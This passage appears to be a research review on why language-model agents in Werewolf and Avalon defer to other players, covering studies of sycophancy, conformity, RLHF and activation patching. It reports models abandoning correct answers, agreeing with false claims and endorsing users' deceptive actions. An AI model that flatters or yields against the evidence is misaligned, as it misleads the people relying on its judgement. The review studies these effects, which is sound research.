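Guo and colleagues call switching at zero entropy "pure sycophancy" and attribute it to training. But they did not compare the models with base models. Consistent answers are also not necessarily well supported. A model might choose the same poor option 100 times because the others are worse, and then reasonably consider a new one.

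Models also yielded more often to suggested options they already found plausible, and generally more often when the prompt attributed the suggestion to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. In Werewolf, a player's claim to be the seer might have a similar effect.

In this experiment, a user applied the pressure, and a model could have learned the answers to the questions in training. A model playing a villager in a new game can't have learned who the werewolf is. With six equally likely suspects, an ideal villager's entropy would be about 2.6 bits, higher than in most of the cases above. Such a villager should be easy to persuade, and yielding to a credible claim may be the right decision.

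Low entropy can also mislead in a game. An agent with a habit like the bias against Benjamin in Dana and colleagues' experiment could name the same player ten times out of ten, with zero entropy and no evidence. Researchers who use this measure in Werewolf would also need to check whether what an agent has observed supports its confidence.

### False claims that outlast the conversation

A false claim does more harm if an agent still believes it after the discussion ends. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) studied these lasting false beliefs in 13 models. They named the phenomenon after the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory, for example that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s.

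Each model first answered 4,838 multiple-choice questions alone. It then met a group of agents who all supported a plausible wrong answer with invented evidence. In one version, the agents had no particular roles. In another, one agent introduced the false answer, one added details, one stressed the group's agreement, one posed as an expert, and one expressed doubts before giving in.

In the short-term test, the researchers asked the model for an answer straight after the discussion. In the long-term test, they summarized the discussion's conclusions, gave the model the summary as background, and asked the question again with no other agents present. Their main measure was the share of originally correct answers that became wrong.

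| Model | Group without roles, short term | Group without roles, long term | Group with roles, short term |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.4 | 3.0 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5 | 11.3 | 35.2 |
| GPT-4o | 46.0 | 36.5 | 56.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53.3 | 49.4 | 63.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7 | 85.1 | 99.5 |

GPT-5 recovered almost completely once the other agents were gone, while Claude 3.5 Haiku kept most of its new errors. Llama 3.1 8B did even worse with the summary than during the discussion.

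Some of the paper's long-term results for the group with roles contradict each other. GPT-5 reportedly lost only 1.67 per cent of its correct answers, while its overall error rate rose from 17.63 to 39.33 per cent. A loss that small could have raised the error rate only to about 19 per cent, even if GPT-5 had corrected none of its original errors. The long-term results for the group without roles don't have this problem.

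More peers had more influence up to a point. In tests of GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the effect of a group without roles levelled off at about seven agents. When the agents had assigned roles, the effect peaked at six agents and then fell, and with nine or more the models made fewer errors than they had alone. Xu, An and colleagues think that such a large, well-coordinated group made the models suspicious. That reaction would be useful in Werewolf, where easy agreement may be a sign of coordination. However, the mix of roles also changed as the groups grew, so size may not fully explain the drop.

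Several Werewolf systems replace old messages with summaries, much as the long-term test did. If a summary records that "Player 2 is a werewolf" but omits who made the claim, an agent can no longer judge it by its source. GPT-5's recovery may not carry over to such a game. Once the group was gone, GPT-5 could fall back on what it already knew about the question, but a villager has no such knowledge of the roles. If the original messages are also gone, the villager may have only the summary to rely on.

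### Who changes whose mind

Batra and colleagues examined how peers' messages affect a model's answers. Three copies of the same model answered a question, read each other's answers and reasons, and revised their own, for three rounds. In a control condition, the agents reconsidered for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's responses. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, all fairly small.

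Many of the agents that changed their answers seem to have decided before they started to reason. The researchers returned to these cases and made each agent answer immediately after reading its peers, before it could write anything. Qwen gave the answer it had switched to in 65.4 per cent of cases, compared with 22.3 per cent in the control condition. The gap was similar for Gemma (48.5 against 12.6 per cent) and smaller for Llama (52.4 against 35.4 per cent).

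This means that an agent's written reasons may not accurately explain why it changed its mind, and neither may the private reasoning that researchers quote from Werewolf games. The agents did not necessarily follow blindly, since a good argument can also convince a reader at once.

The peers' reasons influenced agents more than their answers alone. Batra and colleagues measured the odds that an agent would choose a peer's answer over its own previous one. For Qwen, these odds rose by a factor of about 1.8 when the agent saw only the peer's answer, and about 3.7 when it saw only the peer's reasoning. A player who gives reasons for an accusation may therefore be more persuasive than one who just joins in, even if the reasons are false.

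Agents also gave extra weight to anything labelled as their own. When the researchers presented a peer's text as the agent's previous response, the odds that the agent would choose the answer in that text rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. *When Identity Skews Debate* describes a broader version of this problem, in which agents either defer to their peers or cling to their own earlier answers, and reports that hiding who wrote each response reduces both tendencies. This would be hard to do in Werewolf, where players need to know who said what.

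Agents can be strongly attached to their earlier answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), agents kept their original choice in 92.2 to 96.6 per cent of cases, depending on the setting. Even when an opponent had instructions to disagree, Qwen3.8-27B's probability of choosing its original answer fell by only 2.5 percentage points. Susceptibility to peers is therefore far from universal, and an agent that has publicly committed to an answer may be harder to sway than an undecided one.

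Batra and colleagues also described the peer as a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a good, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. In all three models, the track record mattered more than the title. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description at all.

This is a sensible priority, but players in a hidden-role game can manipulate a track record, as the malevolent seers in Fauchard and colleagues' experiment did. A model that has learned to trust a good record would be especially vulnerable to this tactic.

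The debates increased agreement more than accuracy. They raised accuracy by about one percentage point in two models and by an uncertain amount in the third, compared with a vote on the initial answers. They raised the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 points, compared with the control condition. Groups that began split two to one and ended unanimous settled on the initial majority's answer in 73 to 83 per cent of cases.

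Batra and colleagues measured how much independent judgement remained by calculating the number of "effective" voters as 3/(1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the agents' being right or wrong. The group has three effective voters if the agents err independently (ρ = 0) and one if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). After 12 rounds of debate on questions that had initially divided the group, it had 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in the control condition.

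Agreement among three such agents therefore gives a villager little more evidence than one agent's opinion. Werewolf players might stay more independent because they have different roles and some have private information, whereas the agents in these debates all worked from the same question.

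## Whether training for agreeable answers is the cause

Agents may also side with other players because developers have trained them to be agreeable. Wang and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023, and many researchers have since used it to explain why models abandon correct answers. A mathematical analysis from 2026 shows how such training can make a model more sycophantic. But base models, which have not had this training, also give in to their peers, often more readily than the tuned versions do.

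### From approval to agreement

In its strongest form, the explanation is that the people who compare answers during RLHF tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The reward model learns to predict their choices, so it scores agreement highly, and the language model learns to agree. In a game, the other players' messages appear in the prompt where a user's messages normally would, and the model agrees with them as it would with a user.

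There is good evidence that people like agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving others. Sycophantic answers made people trust the models more, and people's positive feedback on such answers can make later models more sycophantic.

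There is less evidence that training for agreeable answers makes models defer to peers as well as users. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), five of six models conformed more when others were going to evaluate them, which looks like seeking approval. The sixth, Llama 3.1 8B, did not conform at all. In two experiments described below, it gave in to its peers most of the time, so conformity evidently depends a great deal on the set-up.

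### How training can amplify agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when RLHF makes a model agree more. This kind of training favours answers with a high reward but penalizes the model for moving too far from where it started. If training strikes the best possible balance, the result is

π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(βr(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here π_base(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and π(y | x) is the probability after training. r is the reward model's score, and β sets how strongly training favors answers with higher scores. Z(x) is the average of exp(βr) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

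Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees 40 per cent of the time. Agreeing answers get a reward of 1, all others get 0, and β is 1.

- The agreeing answers get a weight of 0.4 × e¹ = 1.087.
- The other answers get a weight of 0.6 × e⁰ = 0.6.
- The model now agrees in 1.087/1.687 = 64 per cent of cases.

With β = 2, agreement would rise from 40 to 83 per cent. If the reward model gave a reward of 1 to corrections instead, training with β = 1 would cut agreement from 40 to 20 per cent. If agreement were rewarded and β = 1, a model that started at 1 per cent agreement would rise to just 2.7 per cent, because this training only changes the weight of answers that the starting model already gives.

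In general, agreement rises if it is positively correlated with exp(βr) among the starting model's answers. Let A be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for any other. The agreement rate then changes by Cov(A, exp(βr))/Z. In the example, the covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × (2.718 − 1) = 0.412, and dividing it by 1.687 gives the rise of 24 percentage points.

In a common type of reward model, if two answers differ in reward by d, people prefer the one with the higher reward with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)). If d is 1, as in the example, they prefer the agreeing answer 73 per cent of the time.

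Agreement can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than correction, though. For example, people might prefer an agreeing answer to each of nine corrections 60 per cent of the time, but prefer a tenth, very convincing correction to the agreeing answer 99 per cent of the time. Agreement would then win 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but the corrections would have a slightly higher average reward, because the reward model fits the 99 per cent preference with a large difference in score.

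Shapira and colleagues then tested real reward models. They took questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models scored the agreeing replies higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, and the correcting replies higher for the rest.

The researchers had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others. A model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than its predecessor.

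Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a false belief. In their worked example, a penalty of 1 would bring agreement back down to 40 per cent, the starting model's rate. The penalty would therefore stop training from making the problem worse but would not remove it. They derived the penalty mathematically and did not train a model with it.

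The theory is about agreement with a user's belief. In Werewolf, a villager hears from several players who contradict each other, so it cannot agree with all of them. We therefore can't predict whom the villager will follow from a learned preference for agreement.

### Base models give in too

If training for approval were the main cause, base models should resist their peers. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) tested this with 400 multiple-choice humanities questions. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a tuned model that gave the correct answer a probability above 80 per cent on every question when asked alone.

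Three other models wrote short arguments for the same wrong answer. The prompt contained the question, the three arguments with the names of the models that wrote them, and a statement that all three models agreed. It ended with "The correct answer is (", so that the tested model had to pick a letter immediately.

Kumarappan and Mujoo define a model's yield as the share of questions on which it moved to the wrong answer. They counted a move when the model's internal state late in its processing was closer to the typical state for the wrong answer than to the one for the correct answer. Llama's yield was 75.75 per cent. A single user who aggressively insisted on the wrong answer produced a yield of 44 per cent, and padding that user's message to the length of the three arguments raised it only to 45.5 per cent.

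They then compared base and tuned versions of four models. The table shows how often each model yielded, as a percentage. In the last two columns, the peers' arguments appeared in the conversation as if the model had written them.

| Model | Named peers, base | Named peers, tuned | Unnamed peers, base | Unnamed peers, tuned | Own turns, base | Own turns, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9 | 75.8 | 90.6 | 81.0 | 100.0 | 97.8 |
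| Mistral 7B | 58.2 | 87.2 | 73.5 | 56.8 | 96.3 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.5 | 15.2 | 50.0 | 24.5 | 56.9 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.8 | 8.3 | 7.6 | 10.7 | 92.1 | 43.2 |

Each model in the table answered only the questions it was sure of when alone, so the base and tuned versions faced somewhat different sets. On questions that both versions were sure of, the base model yielded at least as often as the tuned one in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Both exceptions involved Mistral. With named peers, Qwen's two versions each yielded 4.8 per cent of the time.

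So a model can follow its peers without being trained for approval. Tuning made Gemma much more resistant, hardly changed Llama, and made Mistral more susceptible to named peers but less to unnamed ones.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of RLHF, because "tuned" here covers everything developers did after pretraining. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the base model on example answers. RLHF could have increased yielding while another stage reduced it by more.

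A base model might also give the wrong answer for a different reason, unrelated to pleasing a user. It predicts how a text will continue, and a text in which three sources agree on an answer will probably go on to state that answer. However, the wrong answer overtook the correct one at almost the same point in the processing of the base and tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. This makes it less likely that the two versions give the wrong answer for entirely separate reasons.

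### Where the pressure acts

Kumarappan and Mujoo used activation patching to find where in the model the peers' arguments take effect. A language model processes text in a series of layers, 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. After each layer, it has an internal state, a long list of numbers, for every position in the text. They first ran the model on a question alone and saved its state at the last position, where it was about to answer. They then ran it again with the peers' arguments and, at one chosen layer, replaced the new state at the last position with the saved one. If this restored the correct answer, the peers' arguments had taken effect by that layer.

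The arguments lowered the probability of the correct answer by 76 percentage points on average. Overwriting the state at layers 10 to 12 didn't help, because later layers could still reintroduce the error from the peers' arguments. Overwriting it recovered 29 points at layer 14, 67 points at layer 16, and about 97 per cent of the loss from layer 18 onwards. The pressure therefore acts mainly in layers 14 to 18, and Mistral showed the same pattern.

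The near-complete recovery is unsurprising, since the saved state from a late layer already contains the answer. The point where recovery begins is more informative. The researchers also found that the effect came from attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from elsewhere in the text, and found no detectable role for the other main part.

The researchers also examined features, which are patterns in the model's internal state that seem to represent something recognizable, such as reasoning about a humanities question. Restoring the features that pressure had weakened reduced the wrong answer's probability by 15.6 percentage points, while undoing the increases in other features reduced it by only 2.3. The researchers conclude that peers mainly suppress the model's normal reasoning rather than switch on a special mechanism for agreeing. But restoring the weakened features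 raised the correct answer's probability by just 1.8 points, so these features account for only part of what the model had lost.

A single user seems to influence the same model in a similar way. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* that a user's stated opinion started to affect Llama's answer at around layer 12, before the model retrieved an answer from layer 17 onward. A small set of attention heads carried the opinion. Disabling them removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely reduced accuracy on questions without a stated opinion. Different heads were responsible when the model backed down after the user only asked "Are you sure?", so accepting a claim and backing down when challenged may be partly separate weaknesses.

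None of this shows at which stage of training the weakness arose. Tuning could have strengthened a mechanism in these layers or left it unchanged.

### Unanimity, dissent and warnings

In a test with four peers, Llama gave in less than 13 per cent of the time if at least one peer argued for the correct answer, but 80.25 per cent of the time if all four argued for the wrong one. The rate jumped in the same way with groups of five and six peers. When the arguments appeared as Llama's own earlier turns, it gave in 60.25 per cent of the time even if only three of the four were wrong.

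In the ordinary version, replacing one of three wrong peers with a correct one lowered the rate at which Llama yielded from 75.75 to 5.25 per cent. The same change lowered it from 97.75 to 24.5 per cent when the arguments appeared as the model's own turns, and from 97.75 to 44.25 per cent when they appeared as a software tool's output. A correct peer that gave no reasons still lowered the rate to 13.25 per cent in the ordinary version.

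The dissenter's arguments may not explain the whole effect. The closing line about everyone agreeing had a large effect by itself. With unnamed peers, the yield was 35.75 per cent without that line and 81 per cent with it. The line is no longer true once one of the three peers dissents.

Other models also benefit much less from a dissenter. Across the 23 models in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), one correct dissenter in an otherwise wrong group lowered conformity by 7.5 percentage points on exam questions and by 16 points on short factual questions. The paper attributes the drop to what the dissenter says, not to the break in unanimity. In Werewolf, a seer who speaks up might protect other villagers in the same way, but a lone dissenter can also be a werewolf.

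Kumarappan and Mujoo also tested five warnings in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. The most effective one told the model to be sceptical of claims about what other models or sources had said and to verify them with its own reasoning. It lowered the yield from 75.75 to 10.75 per cent.

The same warning worked less well against other kinds of pressure. When the peers' arguments ended with a plain statement of the wrong answer, the warning lowered the yield from 69.75 to 41.75 per cent. When the prompt contained that statement but no peers, the yield fell only from 64 to 50.25 per cent. A warning about other players' claims might similarly fail against a false summary from the game's software, or a false claim that the agent has already repeated in its notes.

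Another warning, to think step by step, left the yield at 44.25 per cent. This was hardly a fair test of step-by-step reasoning, because the model had to choose a letter before it could write any steps.

The researchers argue that even the best warning affects only the final choice of letter, because the warning had no effect when the prompt didn't force a choice. But they report a calibration fault in that version of the measurement, which kept the yields in all 16 main conditions between 43 and 49 per cent and could easily have hidden the warning's effect. After they recalibrated the measurement for the test with four peers, the jump was less abrupt, with a yield of 36.25 per cent for three wrong peers and 68 per cent for four.

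Kumarappan and Mujoo tested only small models for yielding, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and had them answer multiple-choice questions without a chance to reason. The researchers also estimated that about one in five of the peers' arguments accidentally supported the correct answer. When they left out the affected questions, Llama's yield rose from 75.75 to 85.2 per cent.

Larger models also conform to their peers. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested did so, mostly when the peers' answer was close to one the model might have given itself. Answers far from the model's own had almost no effect. An accusation may therefore be much more persuasive when the agent already half suspects the accused player than when it has no such suspicion.

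### What agents retain after giving in

An agent that agrees only to please the group might still work out the correct answer. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for signs of this in four tuned models. They used questions with an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model has to identify Spain before answering "Madrid". Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer, such as "Rome", and the model answered again.

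Ni and Zou examined the model's internal state at the moment of the second answer, using a method that shows which words the state is leading towards. They measured how often the unstated step, here Spain, was among the top 100 words, and subtracted the rate for a control, such as an unrelated country. A score of 0 means the original step was no more detectable than the control.

They also repeated the test with the agent's first answer hidden. The scores in the table cover only agents that gave in.

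| Model | Gave in, first answer visible (%) | Gave in, first answer hidden (%) | Score, visible | Score, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 8 | 89 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 39 | 73 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25 | 36 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90 | 71 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Many agents that said "Rome" were thus still representing "Spain". They did so even without seeing their earlier answer, which suggests that they worked out the step again from the question.

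In the two Qwen models, the original step could still influence the answer. When the researchers artificially strengthened it, up to 41 per cent of the smaller model's agents and 19 per cent of the larger model's returned to their original answer. When the researchers strengthened an unrelated entity instead, the figures were 8 and 9 per cent. Strengthening the original step had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

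An agent would produce these results if it kept a private view and agreed in public to please others, but also if it worked out its own answer and then decided that three peers were more likely to be right. Ni and Zou caution that an agent can represent a step without believing it. A low score doesn't prove that an agent has changed its mind, either. When a coordinator ordered agents to give a particular answer, the original step was barely detectable in three of the four models, presumably because the agents didn't need to work anything out.

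The most practical result for games may be the effect of hiding a model's first answer. Qwen3.5 4B gave in on 8 per cent of questions when its first answer was visible and 89 per cent when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues found a similar anchoring effect in their test with latitudes. A Werewolf system that drops an agent's earlier statements from its prompt could make the agent much easier to sway, with no change in its training. Llama gave in less often when its answer was hidden, so developers would have to check each model.

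### Rewarding correct answers in the prompt

If agents change their answers to please each other, giving them a stronger reason to be right might help. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tried this in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, using debates among GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Groups of three answered questions, read each other's reasoning and revised their answers twice, and the majority answer counted as the group's.

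Debate often made the groups less accurate. On common-sense questions, accuracy fell in all ten combinations of models. On exam questions, a group of one Llama agent and two Mistral agents scored 40 per cent by voting on their first answers, but 28 per cent after debate. Agents changed from a correct answer to a wrong one more often than from wrong to correct, and they were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it.

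The researchers then changed the prompt, offering each agent a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one and telling it to maximize its total. Harmful changes of answer did not become significantly less common, and in many cases they became more common.

This is some evidence against the idea that the agents knew the right answer and gave it up to be agreeable. An agent that believes its peers are better informed will follow them even if it cares only about being correct. But the prompt only described the payoff. The agents never received it and were not trained on it, so a habit of agreeing from earlier training could have persisted despite the instruction. Wynn and colleagues conclude only that this intervention was not enough by itself.

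Werewolf agents in Game Arena already have a comparable instruction in their prompt, which is to put their team's victory first. A villager can't do that by agreeing with werewolves. If agents in such games still agree too readily, repeating the goal probably won't stop them.

### How both accounts can be true

The formula from Shapira and colleagues includes the starting model's tendency to agree, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that base models yield. A model can acquire this tendency in pretraining, and tuning can then raise or lower it. For example, if a base model agrees 60 per cent of the time and supervised fine-tuning cuts this to 30 per cent, RLHF with a reward difference of 1 and β = 1 would then raise it to 54 per cent, still below the base model's rate.

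In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at these stages in three openly documented models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One test challenged correct answers to maths and medical questions, another asked for the model's view after the user had stated theirs, and the third measured how far models validated users who asked for personal advice. The table shows the average for the three models, in per cent.

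| Test | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 67.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| Matching the user's opinion | 71.7 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 92.9 |
| Validating the user | 47.2 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning affected sycophancy far more than preference tuning, the stage in which a model learns from comparisons between answers. Preference tuning raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Training made the models more agreeable about opinions and personal matters but less likely to abandon correct answers. Whether a model abandons correct answers is closer to what matters in Werewolf.

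*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reached a different conclusion about one of these models, OLMo 3 7B. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference tuning. The preferred and rejected answers came from other models, and the more sycophantic the source of the preferred answers was compared with the source of the rejected ones, the more sycophantic the tuned model became. Preference tuning can therefore make models agreeable even when nobody has rewarded agreement itself.

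*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the disagreement by separating how far a claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer before. Together these determine whether the model changes its answer, and the paper measures both in log-odds. For example, a base model might give its own answer a probability of 60 per cent and the suggested one 30 per cent, a lead of ln(60/30) = 0.69. A tuned model might give them 95 and 1 per cent, a lead of ln(95/1) = 4.55. A claim that shifts the log-odds by 2 would change the base model's answer but not the tuned model's, although it moved both equally.

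This could affect the comparison by Kumarappan and Mujoo. They used only questions on which a model was at least 80 per cent sure, but a model that is 99 per cent sure is much harder to sway than one that is 81 per cent sure. Some tuned models may have changed their answers less often because they were more confident, while giving their peers' answers just as much weight.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 model versions from five lines of development. Claims in the prompt already influenced every base model, and a professor's claim had more influence than an unreliable person's. This responsiveness seems to come from pretraining. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a model began to follow suggested answers within the first few billion tokens (word fragments) of pretraining.

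In conversation, by contrast, base models mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason or another answer. Every tuned version gave up its answer more often than its base model did, no matter how firmly it had held that answer. The base models in Yang, Zehr and colleagues' study abandoned correct answers more readily, but the challenges in that study combined objections with claims, including alternative answers, justifications and citations.

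Both situations occur in Werewolf. A villager who reads an accusation before forming an opinion is much like a model with a claim in its prompt. A seer who announces a result that many other players then doubt is more like a model whose answer has been challenged. If the findings of Yao and colleagues carry over to the game, the villager's susceptibility would come more from pretraining and the seer's more from tuning.

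### What a test inside a game would need

None of these experiments used a hidden-role game. To run one that did, researchers would need several versions of the same model, saved before tuning and after each tuning stage. Base models may not manage a whole game of Werewolf, but they can continue a transcript. The researchers could cut transcripts of finished games just before a vote, give every version the same transcripts, and compare the probabilities each version assigns to each player being a werewolf.

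Each game history should have three versions: one with a particular accusation, one without it, and one that mentions the accused player without accusing them. The test would need both true and false accusations from both sides, since villagers ought to believe some accusations. A model that became more suspicious only after true accusations would have improved, but one that reacted more strongly to every accusation might just have become more agreeable. The researchers would also have to record how sure each version of the model was before the accusation, and test it both before and after it had publicly taken a side.

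Saved versions of a model differ in much more than their tendency to agree, so a training experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could make two copies of one fine-tuned model and train both with RLHF on the same questions, but reward only one copy for agreeing with the user. If that copy then also followed false accusations from other players more often, training for agreeable answers would be a cause of susceptibility in the game. If it agreed with users more often but judged accusations as well as the other copy did, its learned tendency to agree with users would not extend to other players.

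## What agents miss when they judge other players' claims

The last of the three causes the 2023 report proposed is weak critical reasoning. In a hidden-role game, a careful player lists the possible role assignments, discards those that contradict known facts, asks who would gain from making each claim, updates their trust in the speakers, and votes accordingly.

The seer in the 2023 report may have failed at the second step by losing track of a card. In most later examples, agents fail at the third step. They take a claim or suspicious behavior at face value and don't ask why a player might make the claim or act that way.

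### From possible roles to a vote

Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, use a simplified version of Avalon with three good players, two evil players and no special roles. One good player, the Investigator, tries to name both evil players. If the Investigator is Player 1, the other four players are suspects, so there are six possible evil pairs.

- Players 1 and 2 go on a mission, and it fails. Player 1 chose to pass it, so Player 2 must be evil. Three pairs remain.
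- Players 1, 3 and 4 go on the next mission, which also fails. Player 2's partner must be Player 3 or Player 4.
- Player 2 accuses Player 4. Player 2 knows who the partner is and would probably rather see a good player blamed. If evil players in this position accuse the good player four times as often as their partner, the odds are 4 to 1 that the partner is Player 3.
- Player 1 should therefore reject any team with Player 2 on it, and be wary of Player 3.

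An agent that skipped the third step might have turned against Player 4.

Mission results alone were enough to identify the evil pair in only 12 of the 250 games that Saad and colleagues generated. In the rest, the Investigator also needed evidence from how the others talked and voted.

### Merlin would not choose Morgana

In versions of Avalon with Percival, the third step can reveal a player's role before the first mission. Percival knows that two particular players are Merlin and the evil Morgana, but not which is which. *Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which one of the two, player A, proposed a team that included the other, player B.

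- If A is Merlin, then B is Morgana. A knows that B is evil and is choosing B for a mission anyway.
- If A is Morgana, then B is Merlin. A has chosen a good player, which makes the team look trustworthy.

The second explanation is much more likely, so Percival should conclude that A is Morgana. The model playing Percival missed this.

According to the paper, a proficient human would know at once that the proposer must be Morgana. That is slightly too strong, because Merlin might sometimes choose an evil player to hide from the assassin. Suppose there are six players and the team has two members. Morgana doesn't know who Merlin is, so if she picks one of the four good players at random to join her, she picks Merlin 25 per cent of the time. If Merlin would pick Morgana 5 per cent of the time, the odds are 5 to 1, and Percival should be about 83 per cent sure that the proposer is Morgana.

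This is one example from a 2023 model. The games in *AVCORP* have no Percival, so they don't show whether current models would make the inference.

### A player who wants to lose the vote

In *Triadic Werewolf*, Mittal (2026) added a Jester, a player who tries to look guilty, to the game Werewolf. The ten players are six villagers, a doctor, two werewolves and the Jester, with no seer. The Jester wins only if the others vote to exile them, and then both other teams lose. A group that simply exiles whoever looks most suspicious will often let the Jester win. Mittal warned the villagers, the doctor and the werewolves about this in their prompts.

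Mittal ran 60 games with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, none of which is a current frontier model. In each game, one model played all ten roles. The Jester won 55 per cent of the games, the villagers 37 per cent and the werewolves 8 per cent.

The werewolves' votes are the clearest sign of a problem. Werewolves know who the other werewolves are, so anyone else who looks guilty must be innocent or the Jester. Yet GPT-4.1's werewolves helped vote out the Jester on the first day in 60 to 70 per cent of games. With the other two models, the werewolves voted for the Jester on the first day in 20 to 40 per cent of games. GPT-4.1 did no better when Mittal shuffled the roles between games, so the players' names don't explain the result.

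The werewolves may have had no way to recognize the Jester. Mittal had DeepSeek-V3.1 read the finished transcripts and guess every role, and it identified only 25.1 per cent of the Jesters, about the same as random guessing among four roles. Mittal concludes that nothing in the transcripts distinguishes a Jester from a werewolf.

But a werewolf already knows who the other werewolf is, and only has to tell the Jester from the innocent players. The judge's guesses contained some information about that, because the judge recognized 25.1 per cent of Jesters and mistook at most 16.5 per cent of villagers for the Jester, having labelled the other 83.5 per cent correctly.

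A werewolf could also have played safe without recognizing the Jester. Suppose the Jester is five times as likely as any one of the seven innocent players to be the top suspect outside the werewolf team. The top suspect then has a 5/12, or 42 per cent, chance of being the Jester, while each of the other seven players has about an 8 per cent chance. A werewolf who wants an innocent player exiled should therefore vote for one of those seven.

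Mittal also counts killing the Jester at night as self-sabotage, which is less convincing. The werewolves give up a chance to kill a villager, but they remove a player who could have beaten them.

When Mittal replaced the Jester with another villager, GPT-4.1's villagers won all 11 games, compared with 35 per cent of similar games with a Jester. Mittal argues that the model does well in ordinary Werewolf by exiling whoever looks most suspicious, without thinking about anyone's motives. The results fit that explanation, but a Jester would make the game harder for good reasoners too. Without games between people, we can't tell how much of the drop is due to the model.

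The models could reason about these incentives when they played the Jester. In half of the 60 games, the Jester received notes that the same model had written after earlier games. One of DeepSeek's notes recommended voting for someone other than the main suspect to look like a werewolf, but only after the group had exiled the main suspect, because doing so earlier might look like villager behavior. With notes like this, DeepSeek's Jester won seven games out of ten, compared with three without notes. The werewolves may therefore have been able to do the reasoning they needed but didn't habitually use it when they voted.

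### Bad arguments that persuade

*Avalon's Game of Thoughts* also shows an agent accepting an argument it should have rejected. The assassin suggested replacing a good player on a mission team with an evil one, supposedly to balance the team and expose the evil players. The agent playing a loyal servant wrote out its reasoning and still agreed, concluding that evil players could help the mission succeed, even though evil players want missions to fail. The servant could have found the flaw by considering what the assassin stood to gain.

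*Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, 2025) studied persuasion in groups of 140 agents running on Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B. The agents debated the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle about whether a ship is still the same after someone has replaced all its parts. Each agent held one of seven opinions, from strong disagreement to strong agreement with a given statement. At each step, one agent argued its case to another, which could move one point towards that view, reject the argument or ignore it.

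Groups that began evenly spread over the seven opinions ended up agreeing with the statement, whether the statement was that the ship was the same or that it was different. Llama agents accepted most arguments of any kind, while Mistral agents readily accepted arguments for the statement and resisted those against it.

Fallacies of relevance, in which the premises don't support the conclusion, usually appeared in almost half of the arguments. Cau and colleagues conclude that fallacious arguments strongly influenced the agents, but the acceptance rates don't show that the fallacies themselves were persuasive, because an agent that accepts nearly everything will accept bad arguments along with good ones. Cau and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Payandeh and colleagues that compared flawed arguments with sound ones. GPT-4 agreed with the flawed arguments 67 per cent of the time, more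 often than with the sound ones.

All these models are now old, and the puzzle has no correct answer. The agents' preference for whatever statement was under discussion may matter more for hidden-role games. In Werewolf, this statement is often an accusation, such as "Player 5 is a werewolf". An agent with the same preference would tend to accept it, regardless of Player 5's actual role.

### Detecting liars by what they say

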